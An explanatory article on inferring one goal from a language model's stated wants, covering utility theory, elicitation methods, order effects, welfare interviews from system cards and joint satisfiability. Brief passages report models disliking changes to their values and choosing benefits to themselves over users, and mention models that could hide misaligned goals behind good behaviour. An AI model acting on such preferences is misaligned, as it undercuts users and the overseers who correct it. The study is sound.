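# Combining an AI model's stated wants into one consistent goal

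## What it means to combine a model's wants into one goal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often reply that they want things when asked. The replies mention honesty, finishing the task, avoiding harm, and sometimes a say in the model's own future. Combining these wants into one goal means looking for a single ranking of outcomes that accounts for all the replies. Researchers usually write the ranking as numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices fit its beliefs and desires.

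A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one word or word fragment at a time. Companies that run chatbots usually put a system prompt before the user's message, with standing instructions about task, tone or character. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then train it further, in a stage called post-training, until its continuations read like a helpful assistant's replies. These facts affect how much weight to give a model's reply about what it wants. The reply depends on the wording of the prompt, and it can change between two runs of the same prompt because the software usually picks each word at random according to the predicted probabilities. The developers may also have trained the model to give that exact reply.

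Post-training also gives the model a default persona, the character it adopts in conversation, which a prompt can replace. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this default the Assistant and reports that when the model was prompted to adopt an "evil" persona, its preferences among tasks correlated negatively with the Assistant's. A claim about what the model wants is therefore always about what it wants under some persona and prompt.

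### Wants, preferences and goals

A stated want is something a model says, when asked, that it wants, prefers or would choose. It is one kind of self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own states, wants or tendencies. A preference ranks one option above, below or level with another. A list of stated wants may contain no preferences. For example, a model that says "I want to be honest" and "I want to finish on time" hasn't said which it would choose if being honest meant finishing late.

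A goal is an outcome, or an ordering of outcomes, that guides what a system does across situations. A model can produce sentences about honesty without meeting this definition, if no such ordering affects what it does next. The definition doesn't presuppose a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats an AI system's goals as the counterpart of desires and considers "goal" the less loaded word, since even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

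Economists separate stated preferences, which a person reports, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what the person does. This distinction is harder to draw for a language model because nearly everything it does is text. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed more detailed versions of such cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists their work among attempts to elicit revealed preferences, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) holds that the experiment did not test revealed preferences. The stricter usage seems better, because a model's answer to a detailed hypothetical is still a report of what it would do. To observe what it does, a researcher could give it two tasks and record which one it completes.

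### Two senses of "goal representation"

Suppose a researcher asks a model hundreds of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, and one list of numbers predicts nearly all the answers. That list is a goal representation in a mathematical sense, because it is the researcher's summary of the model's preferences. "Goal representation" can also mean a structure inside the network that encodes the goal and helps produce the choices. Finding the list doesn't show that such a structure exists.

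Chalmers distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies its internal workings. He classes work that relies on decision theory's representation theorems (the results that turn preferences into numbers) as behavioural. He traces the distinction to a 1970s argument over "radical interpretation", the problem of working out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person, including internal ones.

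Gilg and colleagues worked in both senses within one study. They showed a model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which task it chose to complete, and used the choices to fit a number to each task, which gave them the mathematical summary. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text), to predict the fitted numbers for tasks it had not seen. The correlation between predicted and fitted numbers was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Since a probe could make such predictions from a task's topic, they built a comparison probe on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about, and it did worse.

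In a more telling test, the researchers added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength and sign of this change, the chance that Gemma chose the first of these tasks went from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that something inside Gemma corresponds to the summary and influences its choices. However, the test covered only choices between pairs of tasks, and measuring how favourably a model represents a task at one moment does not establish that it has a goal that holds across situations.

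Some philosophers would say that requiring an inner structure is too demanding. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whatever its internal structure. On that view, a good enough summary of a model's behaviour might be sufficient grounds for attributing a goal to it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Even for an interpretationist, summarising a model's answers to questions is only a start, because those answers are a small part of what it does.

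### Why people want the summary

The plainest reason to combine a model's wants into one goal is to predict what the model will do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that attributing goals to agents helps explain and predict their behaviour. A single ranking is also compact. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted such rankings to models' answers using 500 outcomes. Those outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the ranking summarises the preferences between them with 500 numbers, one for each outcome.

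Auditors, by contrast, want to catch goals that developers never intended. Chalmers remarks that believing a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal, and a list of the concepts active in the network would not show which of these was true of a system. Arghal and colleagues add the standard worry about relying on behaviour, that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals. The same worry applies, perhaps more strongly, to what a system says about its goals. Auditing therefore needs the internal sense of goal representation much more than prediction does.

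The third reason is that models may have a welfare of their own, and anyone who means to honour a model's wants will need to rank them when two conflict. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to interviewing models when it retires them and documenting any preferences they express about the development and deployment of future models. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full process, and the company gave it a blog afterwards. The Decoder reported that Anthropic remains uncertain about Claude's moral status and doesn't promise to act on a model's preferences in every case, but thinks them worth considering when the cost is low. Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, highlighted the welfare assessment that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models. The assessment found that Claude tended to avoid tasks that might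 contribute to real-world harm, and that it favoured creative work, helping people and discussing philosophy.

### A late report with a possible error

For example, an assistant preparing a report that is due now finds what may be an error. Its stated wants are to finish the task (T), to be honest (H) and to avoid harm (S). The table gives each of the assistant's three options an invented score from 0 to 10 for how well it serves each want.

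| Option | Finish the task (T) | Be honest (H) | Avoid harm (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P: deliver on time with a brief note | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Q: deliver without the doubtful part | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| R: hold the report until it is checked | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Whether adding up each row means anything depends on how much information the scores contain. The totals are 18 for P, 17 for R and 16 for Q, which suggests that the assistant should deliver on time. But suppose the honesty scores record only an order, with P least honest, Q next and R most honest. Then 4, 6 and 9 would express that order just as well as 4, 6 and 7, and R would win with 19.

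### From a ranking to numbers

A ≽ B means that A is at least as preferred as B. Preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both if the options are equally preferred. They are transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents the preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic theorem that, over a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

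To prove this, we can score each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≽ A, so B's score counts every option that A's does. It also counts B, which A's does not, so it is strictly higher. Conversely, the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so any preferences that match it must be too.

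If the assistant ranks R over Q over P, this recipe gives 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent the ranking equally well, as does any other assignment that keeps the order. These utilities are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. They also can't be used to compare risky options. A fair coin toss between R and P averages 2 on the first set of numbers, level with Q, but 50.5 on the second, far above Q.

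Both conditions can fail. The assistant might compare each pair of options by whichever want comes to mind. Suppose it prefers P to Q and Q to R because it judges both pairs on finishing the task. If comparing P with R then brings possible harm to mind, it may prefer R to P. These preferences form a cycle, and no assignment of numbers can represent them, since u(P) would have to be greater than itself. The usual argument against cycles is the money pump. An agent with these preferences that starts with Q would pay a little to swap it for P, a little more to swap P for R, and more again to swap R for Q, ending with Q and less money. Not everyone accepts that this makes cycles irrational. Larry Temkin and others have argued that different considerations may properly matter in different comparisons.

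Completeness is the easiest condition for researchers to get by accident. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked, without treating them as equally good. A forced choice makes the model pick one of two options, so it produces a comparison for every pair, even where the model had none before. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to representing human values by a single utility function because some values may have no common measure. Their alternatives include utilities that are lists or ranges of numbers. Honesty and punctuality may also lack a common measure for a model, and a forced choice would hide this.

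### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms add

Decision theorists use lotteries, options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities, to measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between Q for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of R and a 1/4 chance of P. If we set the utilities u(P) = 0 and u(R) = 1, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so u(Q) = 3/4. The difference in utility between P and Q is therefore three times the difference between Q and R. If the assistant had instead been indifferent when the chance of R was 1/10, u(Q) would be 1/10, only slightly above u(P).

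This calculation assumes that the assistant values a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences justify the assumption. They kept completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and added two axioms:

- Continuity: if C ≽ B ≽ A, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
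- Independence: if B ≽ A, then mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the ranking.

Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives preferred lotteries higher expected utility. The only other functions that represent the same preferences this way are those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive. They differ from u only in their zero and unit, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Ratios of differences in utility are the same for all of them, so the utilities are cardinal. In the example, P, Q and R could instead have utilities of 1, 4 and 5, and the difference between P and Q would still be three times the difference between Q and R.

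The added axioms are open to doubt. An assistant that would not accept even the smallest chance of a lie for any gain in punctuality violates continuity. Many people violate independence in a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Given a choice between a certain $2,400 and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain $2,400. Given a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, they take the chance of $2,500. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 has been replaced with a 66% chance of nothing in both options. Under independence, people who take the certain $2,400 in the first choice should therefore take the 34% chance of $2,400 in the second. No utility function makes both of their actual choices maximise expected utility.

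The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't justify the sum in the table either. Cardinal scales for honesty and punctuality would each have an arbitrary unit, and doubling every honesty score puts R ahead of P by 24 to 22. The theorem starts from preferences over whole options, where the agent has already traded one want against another, so something in the model, or someone outside it, has to make that trade first.

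### Three separate questions

Whether a model's answers are consistent is a question about the mathematical summary. One can test this by fitting a utility function to some of the model's choices and measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of the remaining choices it predicts correctly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports this test for seven models and four kinds of outcome (religion, animals, countries and policy). Mean accuracy was 0.944, and the lowest single figure was 0.889.

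The summary need not drive behaviour, and the same paper also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models did. A consistent ranking might describe how a model answers questions about outcomes but have little influence on how it behaves when those outcomes are at stake.

The evidence may not single out one goal, because different goals can produce the same observations. This is a separate issue from rescaling a utility function, which is harmless because every rescaled version describes the same preferences. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small mazes towards a goal square. In one version the maze contained a key but no door for it to open, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The cause might be a weak second goal, a habit carried over from text in which keys matter, or an error. Similarly, in the report example, an assistant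 that ranks R over Q over P may be protecting the reader from harm or protecting itself from blame. To tell which, someone would have to find a case where the two goals lead to different choices.

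## Collecting what the model says it wants

A researcher has to ask the model what it wants before looking for a single goal, and the form of the question limits what conclusions the answers can support. The table shows how a researcher might ask the assistant with the late report five kinds of question.

| Format | Sample question | What it yields | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open interview | How do you feel about sending a report that may contain an error? | Free text | A reader can tell which wants the text expresses |
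| Rating scale | From 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), how do you feel about sending it late? | A rough order of the things rated | The model uses the points in the same way each time |
| Forced choice | Would you rather (A) deliver now with a brief note or (B) hold the report until someone has checked it? | An order of two options | The model ranks one above the other |
| Choice with a way out | The same, plus (C) they are equally good and (D) it depends | An order, a tie or no ranking | The model doesn't pick C or D just to avoid the question |
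| Stated price | How many hours of delay would you accept to have the figure checked? | A magnitude, in hours | The number matches what the model would choose |

Open interviews work well at the start of an inquiry because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which wants to ask about. The drawback is that someone then has to turn the model's prose into a list of wants. Large studies usually use a second language model, called a judge, to do this, and its readings also need checking. Ratings are easier to tabulate, but averaging them requires assuming that the points on the scale are equally spaced, and the answers don't show whether they are.

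Forced choice avoids both problems because the model only has to pick one of two options. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) started from 200 such questions for an experiment on whether a model's description of itself lets another model reproduce its choices. One question offers "A memorable rounded figure for the headline" against "The exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". A single answer shows only which option the model ranks higher. Repeating the question also shows how often the model picks each option, but reading a 95% share as a stronger preference than a 60% share requires a further assumption. A person offered $10 or $10.01 would take the larger sum every time without caring much about the cent.

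Allowing the model not to choose lets it leave a pair of options unranked, as long as "equally good" and "it depends" are separate answers. A follow-up question can help distinguish the two. If the assistant finds delivering now and waiting for the check equally good, it should prefer waiting once the wait is made slightly shorter. If it still won't choose, the two options are probably unranked. Offering a neutral answer also affects how well the model's stated wants match its behaviour.

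Prices are the only format in the table that directly requires a magnitude, and a model may produce a number without having a stable exchange rate behind it. Such numbers can change with the context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety) gives an example involving a probability. In automated interviews, the model put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, at 41% on average, but in three interviews with staff it gave 15% to 35%. Anthropic suspects that the model had anchored on the answers of an earlier model, whose system card it had been able to read. A safer way to find a price is to vary the delay over a series of forced choices and see where the model switches its choice.

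Changing only the answer format can change the result. In a small experiment, the experimenter gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of tasks drawn from a set of twelve. Ten were among those an earlier Claude model had most or least preferred, and the other two were doing nothing and doing anything the model liked. In one version, the models replied freely and another model identified their choice. In the other, they had to fill in a fixed field with one of the two options. The experimenter turned the choices into a rating for each task, with doing nothing at zero. Each task's rating was on the same side of zero in both versions, but its size often differed, for some tasks by more than the margin of error. This was partly because, when replying freely, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured.

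The experimenter also offered two tasks in a row as one option, using only the fixed field. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, though far from perfectly. Haiku ranked doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. The single-task ratings alone would not show this.

### Fresh conversations, repeats and rewordings

A model's reply depends on everything in the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If a researcher asks every question in one conversation, the model may repeat its first answers because they are in the text, which makes agreement among the answers poor evidence of a stable want. Babu and colleagues found that models with another model's answers to 110 questions in their prompt reproduced those answers almost as closely as the other model did on a second run. The models also picked up accidental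 patterns, such as the chosen option always being listed first in past choices. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes both influences.

Each question needs to be asked more than once because the software picks words at random. In most of their runs, Babu and colleagues asked each question four times, twice in each order. That is enough to estimate an average over many questions, but it gives only a rough estimate for any single question. A model that chose its answers at random would give the same answer all four times on about one question in eight.

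Researchers also reword questions, because repeating the same wording can't show whether the answer depends on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered to a limited set of partners in April 2026, reports such a test. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and counted how often an answer disagreed with the model's majority answer. This flip rate was 8% for Mythos Preview and under 24% for every model in the comparison.

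Context can affect a model's answers even when the flip rate is low. In the same set of questions, Mythos Preview chose a benefit to itself over saving a user several hours in 59% of cases. When the prompt opened by saying that the question came from Anthropic's welfare team, the figure was 83% or 91% (the card gives both). Paraphrases don't test for this effect because they change the wording of the question, not what the model is told about who is asking.

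### How often answers fail the checks

The simplest check is to swap the two options. If the model preferred the exact figure when it was option B, it should still prefer it as option A. Babu and colleagues put their 200 questions to six models in both orders, 7,200 calls in all, and kept a question only if at least five of the six models had the same majority choice either way. Ninety questions failed. The researchers had meant to require agreement from only two-thirds of the models, and 40 of the 90 would have passed that test. The other 50, a quarter of all the questions, still lacked stable answers. The failures included most of the questions about aesthetic taste, which the researchers had added as a control because they expected no differences between models. This fits the idea that position matters most where a model has little preference.

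Babu and colleagues also screened 20 candidate models. To pass, a model had to do three things:

- give a usable A or B in at least 95% of calls;
- have the same majority choice in both orders on at least 70% of the questions, a score they call order-robustness;
- reach an average decisiveness of 0.30, where a question scores 0 if the answers split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous.

Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers but reversed its choice 78% of the time when the options were reordered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.575 on order-robustness, short of the required 0.70. Choosing at random would score about 0.5, because the majority answers under the two orders would match half the time. Sonnet's score is close enough to 0.5 that noise could account for much of it, while Llama's is so far below that only a habit of choosing by position would produce it. Sonnet's failure is also less certain than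 Llama's because the test apparently had only 40 questions, and Sonnet missed the threshold by five.

Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models with a flip rate under 24% in Anthropic's test. The subject matter probably explains this. Anthropic's questions set benefits to the model against help or harm to users, and post-training gives models strong leanings on such trade-offs, whereas few models can have strong leanings about rounding a headline figure. Stability therefore depends on both the model and the questions, so a researcher who changes the questions has to check it again.

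Some failures come from the software used to run the study. Babu and colleagues used a program that recorded the first A or B it found in each reply, so it counted a reply such as "I cannot select A or B" as a vote for A. Only 163 of 96,504 replies in their main runs contained both letters, and stricter rules barely changed the results they rechecked, but the same program could seriously distort the results of a study where models often decline to answer. The researchers also found that a software tool had supplied an older version of a Mistral model than the one they wanted, without warning them. The older version's majority choices matched those of the intended version on 85% of questions, compared with 92.5% for two copies of the same version.

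### Averaging an order effect or discarding the question

If the order of the options affects the model's answer, a researcher can average the results from the two orders or drop the question. Averaging puts each option first equally often, but it can still cause problems, as its effect on four ways of answering shows. A and B are the two options.

| How the model answers | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Average |
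| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers A, with no pull from position | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Prefers A equally, with a strong pull towards the first option | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The model that always takes the first option picks A and B equally often, so it looks indifferent, although its answers contain no information about how it compares them. In the bottom row, a real preference is still visible, but averaging makes it look much weaker than it is.

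The last two rows come from a simple model of the position effect. Let v be the log-odds of choosing A if position had no effect, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Suppose position adds b to the log-odds when A comes first and subtracts b when A comes second. With v = 1 and b = 3, the log-odds are 4 and −2, which correspond to 98% and 12%. Under this assumption, the average share is always on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the original preference. This requires more than a handful of answers, because with only a few the share can easily be 0% or 100%, which has no finite log-odds.

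Discarding questions has a different drawback. In this model, the majority choice is the same in both orders only if the preference is stronger than the effect of position. Dropping the questions where the choice changes removes pure habits, but it also removes weak but real preferences, such as the one in the bottom row. The remaining questions will then look more consistent than the original set. Any consistency figure for the 110 questions that Babu and colleagues kept describes only those questions, not the 200 they began with.

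Their discarded questions also show how often the ambiguity arises. With both orders combined, DeepSeek-V3's answers tied on 30 of the 90 questions, GLM-4.5-Air's on 18 and Grok 4.3's on 12. We can't tell from a tied total whether a model was indifferent or was choosing by position.

Discarding the order-sensitive questions made sense for Babu and colleagues, who needed questions that would reliably separate one model from another. It is riskier for someone trying to infer a goal, since a goal should also account for the weak preferences. It is better to keep the results for the two orders separate and run the analysis with and without the order-sensitive questions. If removing those questions changes the inferred ranking, the ranking relied on them too heavily.

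### How a developer asks

For the Mythos Preview card, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, interviewed Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, with about 50 interviews on each. One opening question was "How do you feel about your lack of long-horizon memory?" The interviewer varied its style, persona and follow-up questions. At the end, Mythos Preview gave its overall view, suggested a change that might improve its situation, and rated its feelings and its uncertainty on 7-point scales. Anthropic reported only the opinions that appeared in most interviews.

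Mythos Preview was consistently negative about abusive users, about having no input into its own training and deployment, and about possible changes to its values. Its language and ratings were mild, with 43.2% of ratings mildly negative, 20.9% neutral and 33.8% mildly positive. Only 2.1% were stronger in either direction. Because nearly every rating fell on one of three neighbouring points, topics can be told apart only by averaging over many interviews. Anthropic notes that neither the interviewer nor the model had any extra information about the model's circumstances, so some of these wants may be based on mistakes. Anthropic held three further interviews in which the model could read internal documents and question a researcher.

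To measure task preferences, Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks and asked it to complete whichever it preferred. A language model had written the 3,600 tasks, basing 3,170 on real use of Claude. The other 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own subject. Anthropic ran the comparisons as a 50-round tournament and used the choices to give each task an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses that is also used to rank chess players. If every task appeared once a round, the tournament used 90,000 comparisons out of nearly 6.5 million possible pairs.

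Because Mythos Preview went on to do the task it chose, its choice is closer to a revealed preference than to a stated want. Anthropic also tried other prompts, including one that asked the model to choose a task without doing it. Most of the rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But when Anthropic asked which task seemed most helpful, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's preferences, which suggests that the model doesn't simply pick whatever it considers most helpful.

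A judge model had scored every task on seven features. Its scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of what the models preferred. Among the models tested, Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty and were the only ones with a significant positive correlation with agency. One of its highest-rated tasks was to help a worried owner understand a dog's blood tests, and one of its lowest was to help a car dealership employee sabotage a customer's car. Difficulty was itself correlated with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so any of the three could explain the preference for difficult tasks.

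Anthropic addressed this in the Opus 5 card of July 2026. It generated families of tasks that differed only in one feature, such as difficulty, then measured how often each version was chosen over tasks from a fixed reference set. Every model preferred moderately difficult tasks, a peak that a single correlation would have missed. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, preferred the hardest versions to the easiest, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest to the hardest, and Opus 5 showed no clear preference between them. Aversion to harmful tasks was the largest effect that all the models shared. Anthropic also reran the tournament with 3,640 tasks, and Opus 5's ranking agreed more closely with Mythos 5's (0.88) than with Opus 4.8's (0.78).

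Anthropic expanded the interviews from 17 topics to 41 questions, with about 25 interviews on each. Opus 5's average rating was 4.66, where 4 is neutral and 5 is mildly positive. Anthropic also had some interviewers lead the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones, and the average rating differed by 0.58 between the two groups. That gap was among the smallest of the models compared, but it is nearly as large as the 0.66 between Opus 5's average and neutral.

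Anthropic now also interviews unfinished versions of a model at regular intervals during post-training. Most of Opus 5's views settled early. When it was asked whether Anthropic had the right to create it, the share of its answers that leaned towards no rose from 0% to 18%, then fell to 9% by release. Anthropic says it doesn't train for either answer and doesn't know what caused the shift.

Anthropic also rewrote the prompt for forced choices between a benefit to the model and preventing harm to a user. Opus 5 had reasoned that it would refuse to cause the harm in any case, so it could safely take the benefit, which was not the question Anthropic meant to ask. Anthropic retested every model with the new prompt and warns against comparing the results with those in earlier cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi found few surprises in the welfare assessment for a newer model,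 Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

### What to record

Anyone who collects a model's wants should keep:

- the exact model version, the company or software that ran it, the date and the settings, including how much randomness they allowed;
- the full prompt, with any system prompt and earlier conversation;
- the question format and every answer it permitted;
- each reply word for word, refusals included, and the rule that turned replies into choices;
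- the number of repeats, with separate results for each wording and each option order;
- the discarded questions, the rule for discarding them, and whether that rule came before the data;
- the name and instructions of any model that acted as interviewer or judge.

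## Checking whether the wants can all be satisfied together

A set of wants is jointly satisfiable if at least one available option satisfies all of them. To check this, a researcher first has to turn each want into a condition that any option either meets or fails. Models rarely state their wants precisely enough to determine these conditions, so the researcher's choices in writing them partly determine whether the wants count as jointly satisfiable.

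### From a sentence to a condition

Suppose the assistant with the late report says "I want to be honest". If this means always being honest, an option fails whenever it leaves the reader with a false belief the assistant could have corrected. Delivering on time with a brief note (P) then fails if the note is too vague for the reader to see that a figure may be wrong.

If it means "usually", the condition applies to a long run of reports, so no single report can break it. An assistant that aims to be honest in 95% of cases could choose P, Q or R today. To test this reading, the researcher has to compare policies, such as "deliver on time whenever the doubt is minor", and estimate how often each would mislead someone.

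The assistant may also mean that it prefers honesty, other things being equal. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines a goal as a preference of this kind, where an outcome that satisfies the goal is at least as good as one that doesn't if the two are otherwise the same. Such a want rules out no option, so it can't make a list of wants unsatisfiable. It also doesn't rank P, Q and R, because they differ in punctuality and risk as well as honesty.

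Wellman and Doyle objected to the habit in AI planning of treating a goal as a yes-or-no test. In their example, a hungry monkey wants bananas, but some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without, for instance if the monkey slips on a peel along the way. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman add that goals treated as absolute can't represent degrees of satisfaction.

We also need to specify which "other things" are held equal. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. If we describe outcomes by the coat and the rain separately, wearing the coat is not a goal, because the preference reverses when the rain stops. But wearing it is a goal under another description they construct of the same outcomes, in which the coat can vary on its own only when it rains. One remedy they mention is to restate the goal in more basic terms,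 such as staying dry. A model's "I want to add a caveat" probably needs the same treatment. The model may want caveats only on doubtful figures, and then "I want readers to know how reliable each figure is" would state the want better.

Language models can do some of the translating. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use one to turn a user's sentences into formulas for planning software. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula requiring that the kids are never at the store during the plan. They define the translator so that it can also return nothing when no formula fits. A judge model that reads interviews should also be able to return nothing, since a want such as "to be treated with respect" may not match any of the available conditions.

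Some wants are requirements and others are only hopes. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a planning tool that separates the two. The user selects hard goals, which the plan must satisfy. The tool treats the rest as soft goals and lists those the plan also happens to satisfy. If no plan satisfies all the hard goals, the user can ask for the smallest groups of them that can't be satisfied together. A researcher could sort a model's wants the same way, ideally by asking the model which ones it would never give up.

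For wants that come in degrees, the researcher also has to choose a cut-off. In the report example's table, a score of 5 for honesty could count as honest enough or not. The researcher can set a cut-off for each want without putting honesty and punctuality on a common scale, which adding up the scores would require.

### Logic, resources and circumstances

Two wants that logically contradict each other can never both be satisfied, even with more time or better options. An example is "I want to see every draft before it goes out" and "I want some drafts to go out without my seeing them." Such a pair is a reason to recheck the translation first, and to check that both statements came from the same persona and prompt.

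Other wants compete for time or resources. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a parent who hopes to go shopping, cook dinner and take the kids to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so the parent has to give up one, though wanting both isn't contradictory. A longer evening or a second adult would remove the conflict. Finishing the report on time and having someone check it also compete for time.

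A conflict can also depend on rare circumstances. *ACoRe* (2023), a paper on conflicting software requirements, gives the example of a pump in a mine. One goal is to have the pump off when there is methane, and another is to have it on when the water is high. The goals conflict only when methane and high water occur together. Software engineers call such a situation a boundary condition.

Interviews about ordinary work would probably miss the boundary conditions of a model's wants. The assistant can be honest and punctual for months before a possible error turns up just ahead of a deadline. A researcher can look for such cases by listing the circumstances that trigger each want and then combining them. Software engineers then assess how likely and how severe each conflict is, and doing the same for a model would keep a far-fetched conflict from dominating the analysis.

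### Finding the largest satisfiable sets and the smallest conflicts

The basic procedure is to list the options, mark which wants each one satisfies, and look for two kinds of sets of wants. In a largest satisfiable set, some option satisfies every want, but no option would if we added another want from the list. These sets can differ in size, because "largest" means only that nothing can be added. In a smallest conflict, no option satisfies every want, but removing any one want leaves a set that some option does satisfy. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (Ijima and Yawata, 2026) defines both for any kind of constraint and calls them maximal satisfiable subsets and minimal unsatisfiable subsets.

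The table applies the procedure to the report example, where the wants are to finish the task (T), be honest (H) and avoid harm (S). The options are to deliver the report with a brief note (P), deliver it without the doubtful part (Q) or hold it (R).

| Score that counts as satisfied | P | Q | R | Largest satisfiable sets | Smallest conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | T | T, H, S | H, S | {T, H, S} | None |
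| 6 or more | T | H | H, S | {H, S} and {T} | {T, H} and {T, S} |
| 8 or more | T | None | S | {T} and {S} | {H} and {T, S} |

Q satisfies all three wants with a cut-off of 5, but no option does with a cut-off of 6, even though the assistant's wants and options haven't changed. With a cut-off of 8, honesty can't be satisfied even on its own, because no option scores that high for it. Anyone who reports that a model's wants conflict should therefore give the cut-offs and try others to see whether the conflict remains.

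To find the largest satisfiable sets, we list the wants that each option satisfies and delete any set contained in another. This works because a set of wants is satisfiable only if a single option satisfies all of them. At a cut-off of 6, {H} is contained in {H, S}, so {H, S} and {T} remain.

We can find the smallest conflicts by looking at which wants each option fails. A set of wants is a conflict exactly when every option fails at least one want in it. At a cut-off of 6, P fails H and S, Q fails T and S, and R fails only T. Every conflict must therefore contain T, because R fails nothing else, and either H or S, because P fails only those two. Q adds no further requirement, because it also fails T.

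The same sets show what the assistant would have to give up. It can drop T and keep {H, S}, which R satisfies, or drop both H and S and keep {T}, which P satisfies. The first option gives up fewer wants, but the count doesn't measure how much each want matters. Choosing between the two options requires a rule for resolving conflicts.

### When every pair is compatible

Checking the wants two at a time can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose the assistant has only the three options in the next table, and the reader must act on the report as soon as it arrives, so a marked error could still do harm.

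| Option | Finish the task (T) | Be honest (H) | Avoid harm (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver on time with the possible error clearly marked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliver on time with the doubtful section removed and no mention of it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hold the report until someone has checked it | No | Yes | Yes |

Each pair of wants has an option that satisfies it, but no option satisfies all three, so the smallest set of wants that conflict is {T, H, S}. If a researcher asked the assistant whether it could be both honest and punctual, punctual and harmless, or honest and harmless, the right answer would be "yes" each time.

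This conflict disappears if the assistant can remove the doubtful section and tell the reader it did so. Whether wants can all be satisfied together depends on which options are listed, and a conflict may only mean that the researcher left one out. In Anthropic's forced choices, Claude Opus 5 similarly reasoned that it could take the benefit because it would refuse to cause the harm.

### Searching a long list of wants

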